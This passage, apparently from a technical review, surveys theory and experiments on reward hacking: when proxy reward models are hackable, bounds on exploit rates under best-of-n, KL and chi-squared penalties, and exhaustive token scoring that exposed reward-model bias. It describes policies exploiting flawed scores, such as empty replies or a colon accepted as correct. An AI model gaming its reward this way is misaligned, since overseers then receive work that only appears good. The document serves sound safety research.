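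The simplest version of the proof uses the same trick. It starts with a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both, and mixes them in every proportion. Any other policy has the same true reward as one of these mixtures and the same score as one of them, though not always the same one. The policy that always writes B has the same true reward as the mixture with 60% A and the same score as the mixture with 40% A. If the two proportions differ, a mixture between them produces a reversal. An unhackable reward model must therefore match every policy to the same mixture as the true reward, so it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues use a geometric argument to extend the result to agents that make a new random choice at every step.

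The theorem also holds for the set of policies whose score is close to the maximum, so ignoring low-scoring policies does not help. A finite list of policies, however, can have an unhackable proxy. In one example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the true reward is one point per room. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. Training adjusts a language model's weights almost continuously, so it does not choose from a short list of policies, but a developer picking among ten saved checkpoints does.

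The theorem rules out a complete guarantee, but it doesn't show that any particular reward model will do harm. In the three-response example, further optimization leads to A, the best response, so the loss is temporary. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts every reversal, however small or unlikely. They also note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

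### Errors in a learned environment

Some agents train inside a world model, a learned simulation that predicts what will happen after each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation in the same way for these models. A world model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that every imperfect world model is exploitable on any set of policies that can vary continuously, again apart from trivial cases.

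The proof needs a different method because a policy's value depends linearly on the rewards but not on the predicted transitions. It compares the directions in which a small change to the policy would raise each value fastest. Wherever these directions differ, some small change raises one value and lowers the other. The two values rank all policies identically if the directions agree everywhere. Skalse and colleagues' theorem follows as a special case. A finite list of policies gives less protection here, because the conditions that ensure an unhackable reward do not ensure an unexploitable world model.

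The paper then relaxes the definition by counting a reversal only if both values differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, measured by total variation distance. No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ can then occur if the agent's effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to it, is at most

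$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and an error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires reducing the error to 0.01%, so planning about ten times further ahead takes a simulation a hundred times more accurate.

This guarantee depends on the largest error over all states and actions, so a single badly predicted action can make it useless. A reward model has a similar guarantee. If its score is within $e$ points of the true reward on every possible response, its average score for any policy is also within $e$ points of that policy's average true reward. A tester cannot establish from samples that the scores are this accurate, because the $e$-point limit must also hold for responses nobody sampled.

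### What the highest-scoring input leaves open

Even if an optimizer always found the highest-scoring response, its outputs would not show how the reward model scores other responses.

Researchers who study image networks face the same problem with feature visualization. They adjust an image until it activates one unit of the network as strongly as possible, then treat it as a picture of what the unit detects. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the network, such images do not determine how the unit responds to other inputs.

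The argument carries over to reward models, because a score is also a single number that a network computes from its input. Suppose two reward models give their highest score, 10, to the same string of gibberish, and score ordinary answers between 0 and 5. One ignores self-praise and the other adds two points for it. A perfect optimizer returns the gibberish in both cases, so we cannot tell the two models apart from its output. But a policy that never finds the gibberish may learn to praise itself from the second reward model and not from the first.

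No response can score higher than the maximum, but to learn more than that, a tester has to assume something about how scores vary. For instance, if replacing one token could change the score by at most 0.1 points, every string within 20 replacements of the gibberish would score at least 8. The usual training of a reward model doesn't enforce such a limit.

### Limiting how much more likely an output can become

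More useful guarantees restrict the policy instead of the reward model. Suppose that no output is more than $C$ times as likely under the optimized policy as under the starting policy:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\le C\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and } y.$$

Adding up the probabilities of all exploiting outputs shows that the exploit rate can grow by a factor of at most $C$. The same limit applies to the average size of the reward model's error. Both limits cover outputs that nobody has seen, as long as those outputs were rare or their errors were small on average under the starting policy.

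For best-of-$n$, $C$ is at most $n$. If 10,000 outputs from the starting policy contain no exploits, the policy's exploit rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The rate after best-of-16 is then below 0.48%. After best-of-1,000, the upper bound is 30%, and once $n$ passes about 3,300, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information.

Testing the best-of-16 outputs directly would give the same limit from the same number of samples. The 10,000 samples make 625 groups of 16, and if none of the 625 winners is an exploit, the exploit rate is below $3/625=0.48\%$. The tester also reads only 625 outputs instead of 10,000. But the bound from the starting policy holds for any way of choosing among 16 samples, so it still applies after the developer repairs or replaces the reward model. This requires the tester to count every output that would be unacceptable whatever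 its score, such as gibberish, because a new reward model may have different exploits.

A similar bound applies to quantilizers, which Skalse and colleagues list among the alternatives to maximizing a reward. A quantilizer picks at random from a top-scoring share of the starting policy's outputs. If that share is 1/16, no output becomes more than 16 times as likely as it was under the starting policy.

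Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a much weaker bound. Its exact optimum, given earlier, weights each output by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the price per nat, so

$$C\le e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\tau}.$$

If the range of scores is three times $\tau$, this factor is 20, and an exploit rate below 0.03% stays below 0.6%. The limit rises to 4.5% at five times $\tau$ and 89% at eight times. At ten times $\tau$, the factor is 22,000. A developer can improve the bound by capping the score, because the gap between the highest score and the starting policy's average can replace the full range in the formula. With a cap three points above the average and $\tau=1$, the factor is again 20.

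Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so even this bound may fail for the policy it produces. The developer can enforce a limit by computing each output's probability under the starting and trained policies and discarding any output that is more than $C$ times as likely under the trained policy. If half the outputs for a prompt remain, none of them is more than $2C$ times as likely as it was under the starting policy.

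But such a filter would discard much of what training achieved. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio, so $C$ is at least $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. After 10,000 clean outputs, a limit below 1% requires $C$ to be at most 33, so the divergence can be at most 3.5 nats. Past 8.1 nats, the limit exceeds 100%, so a bound on the largest ratio can no longer turn those 10,000 clean outputs into a guarantee about the optimized policy.

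### Penalizing the average ratio

The chi-squared divergence uses the average ratio instead of the largest one:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]-1.$$

Chi-squared divergence increases far more than KL divergence when a rare output becomes common. Raising an exploit's share from $p$ to $q$ produces a chi-squared divergence of at least $(q-p)^2/(p(1-p))$. For self-praise in every response, this is 999. For triple spaces in 39% of responses, the chi-squared divergence is about 150 billion, while the KL divergence is only 10 nats. Using chi-squared divergence also blocks the heavy-tailed construction described earlier, because the policy with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

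Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this divergence to guarantee a minimum for the true reward. They assume that score and true reward have a correlation of $\rho>0$ over the starting policy's outputs. Let $a$ be the average gain in score after optimization and $g$ the average gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the starting policy. Then

$$g\ \ge\ \frac1\rho\left(a-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

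The score consists of a part that follows the true reward and a part that is uncorrelated with it. The uncorrelated part can contribute at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$ to the gain, so any gain beyond that must come from the true reward. The theorem applies only if the optimized policy never produces an output that the starting policy can't, because the correlation is measured only over outputs the starting policy can produce.

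Best-of-n shows how demanding this requirement is. When scores vary continuously, its chi-squared divergence is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, or roughly $n/2$ for large $n$. If the scores are also normally distributed, $a$ is the average maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The table gives the correlation above which the theorem guarantees that the true reward rises.

| $n$ | Chi-squared divergence | Gain in score (standard deviations) | Correlation needed |
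|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 1.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 49.3 | 2.51 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 3.24 | 0.99 |

If the reward model's error is independent of the true reward and has the same variance, the model's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with the true reward, and the guarantee holds only up to $n=12$. If the error and the true reward were also both normally distributed, the true reward would keep rising with $n$. The theorem cannot guarantee this because it must hold for every true reward with that correlation, including one that is very low exactly where the scores are highest.

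Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate this worst case exactly. They allow any true reward that has the assumed correlation with the score, and find

$$g\ \ge\ \rho a-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-a^2}.$$

For best-of-100 with a correlation of 0.8, the sharper formula allows a loss of at most 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 2.1 under Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. Both formulas turn positive at the same point, though, so the sharper one doesn't change the correlations in the table or extend the range in which the true reward is sure to improve. Liu, Sun and Zheng also train policies to maximize the worst case, and report better worst-case rewards across several simulated environments than with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

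Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on language models with a large reward model in place of the true reward, as Gao and colleagues had done. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. These are medians of five runs, and the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the difference between the penalties could be due to chance. The researchers also chose the strength of each penalty that gave the best true reward, which a developer could not normally observe. They found that enough optimization could hack the large reward model too.

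For agents that act over many steps, penalizing how far each choice departs from the starting policy may not be enough. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the starting policy at each step, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize the divergence between the two policies in the situations they reach and the actions they take over time. They prove that almost all penalties on individual choices fail to guarantee a minimum for the true reward. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

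### Small average error, large loss

Making the reward model very accurate on average is not enough to avoid these restrictions. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 responses exactly right. The remaining one is worthless but scores 1, while no other response scores above 0.9. The average squared error is 0.001, and at least 99.8% of randomly chosen pairs are in the right order. Yet best-of-1,000 returns a worthless response 63% of the time.

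Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general result. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average squared error over the starting policy's responses to a prompt. They compare best-of-n with any other policy that a developer might have wanted, such as one that writes only good answers. The coverage coefficient $C^*$ is the average ratio of that policy's probabilities to the starting policy's, which equals one plus its chi-squared divergence. Up to constant factors, best-of-n falls short of the desired policy by at most

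$$R\,\frac{C^*\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2},$$

where $R$ is the highest possible reward, and $n$ must be large enough relative to $C^*$. More samples shrink the first term, because a good response is more likely to be among them. They increase the second term, because a response with a large error is also more likely to be among them. In the example, the second term is 0.13 at $n=16$ and reaches 1, the whole range of rewards, at $n=1{,}000$.

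No better proof could remove the second term, because Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n loses about $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, apart from logarithmic factors, even though the starting policy covers good responses well. A small average error therefore cannot guarantee a small loss when $n$ is large.

They also prove that every method that works from samples and their scores falls short of the desired policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}$ in some cases. If good responses are rare under the starting policy, $C^*$ is large, so finding them safely requires a very accurate reward model.

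Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, comes within a constant factor of this limit. It samples from the policy that best balances the score against a chi-squared penalty with price $\beta$,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\max\left\{\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. No output can become more than about $R/\beta+1$ times as likely. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is 11, whereas the bound for a KL penalty at a price of 0.1 is 22,000. The two prices are not equally strict, but the factor grows in proportion to $1/\beta$ under one penalty and exponentially in $1/\tau$ under the other. A starting exploit rate below 0.03% would stay below 0.33%. The guarantee also survives any number of further samples, because the penalty and not $n$ controls how far the policy moves.

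In one experiment, researchers used a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model to choose among 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini to grade-school math questions. Best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the starting policy, while InferenceTimePessimism left it about the same. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 12.4%. As in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, these results use the best penalty strength, so a developer who had to guess it might do worse.

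All these guarantees assume that the developer knows the correlation or the average squared error over the starting policy's whole distribution. A sample can miss the rare outputs that contribute most. An exploit with a probability of $10^{-12}$ adds 1 to the average squared error if its own error is a million points. Capping the scores helps here too. Suppose no error can exceed 10 points and a sample of 10,000 outputs contains no large error. With 95% confidence, outputs with large errors have a total probability below 0.03%, so they add at most $0.0003\times10^2=0.03$ to the average squared error. Confirming that the sampled errors are small still requires knowing the true reward of all 10,000 outputs.

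### Scoring every possible response

If there are few enough possible responses, a tester can score every one without needing a search or a starting policy. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) does this for single-token responses. It scores every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which means about 128,000 answers for reward models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. It covers ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

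The rankings differed greatly between reward models, even between some from the same developer. The models also tended to overrate common tokens, and their scores depended on how the question was framed. One 2-billion-parameter model gave some of its highest scores to "LOVE", "wonder" and "bliss". Its lowest-scoring tokens included "murderers" and "massacres", but also "pathologist" and "blacks". Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically devalued references to some identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training them to penalize harmful text.

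An optimizer that searches for high scores would never return the tokens at the bottom of the list, so it could not have revealed this bias. Scoring every token reveals unfairly low scores as easily as unfairly high ones. It would also cover every one-token exploit, such as the colon that some LLM judges accepted as a correct answer. But someone still has to decide which scores are wrong. To do this, Christian and colleagues compared the rankings with judgements that internet users had made about people, things and concepts.

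The 2-billion-parameter model's scores span more than 14 points, although all the responses are one token long. Any limit on how much a single token can change the score must therefore be at least 14 points. This range also makes the bound for the KL-regularized optimum useless at $\tau=1$, because $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million.

Scoring every possible response quickly becomes impractical as responses get longer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 10,000 scores per second, it takes 13 seconds for one-token responses, 19 days for two tokens and more than 6,000 years for three. These times are for a single prompt, and rewording the prompt can change the scores. For longer responses, Christian and colleagues switched to a gradient-based token search.

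Formal certification would replace this enumeration with a proof about a whole set of responses. A common approach starts with the range of values each input to the network can take and calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer. This gives a true upper bound on the score, but the bound may be far too high because the calculation does not account for how values depend on one another. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x-x$ is always 0, but subtracting the two ranges separately gives anything from −1 to 1. This error can build up over dozens of layers until the bound exceeds any score the reward model ever gives. None of the studies discussed here provides such a certificate for a reward model with billions of parameters.

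Even a tight bound on the score would not rule out flaws, because the true reward has no formula to put into the proof. A certificate could therefore cover only sets of responses whose quality is known in advance. For example, if the answer to a mathematics problem must be a number in digits, every response without digits is wrong. A proof that none of these responses scores above a correct solution would rule out the empty replies that policies learned in some of the earlier experiments, but it would not cover a wrong solution with a number at the end.
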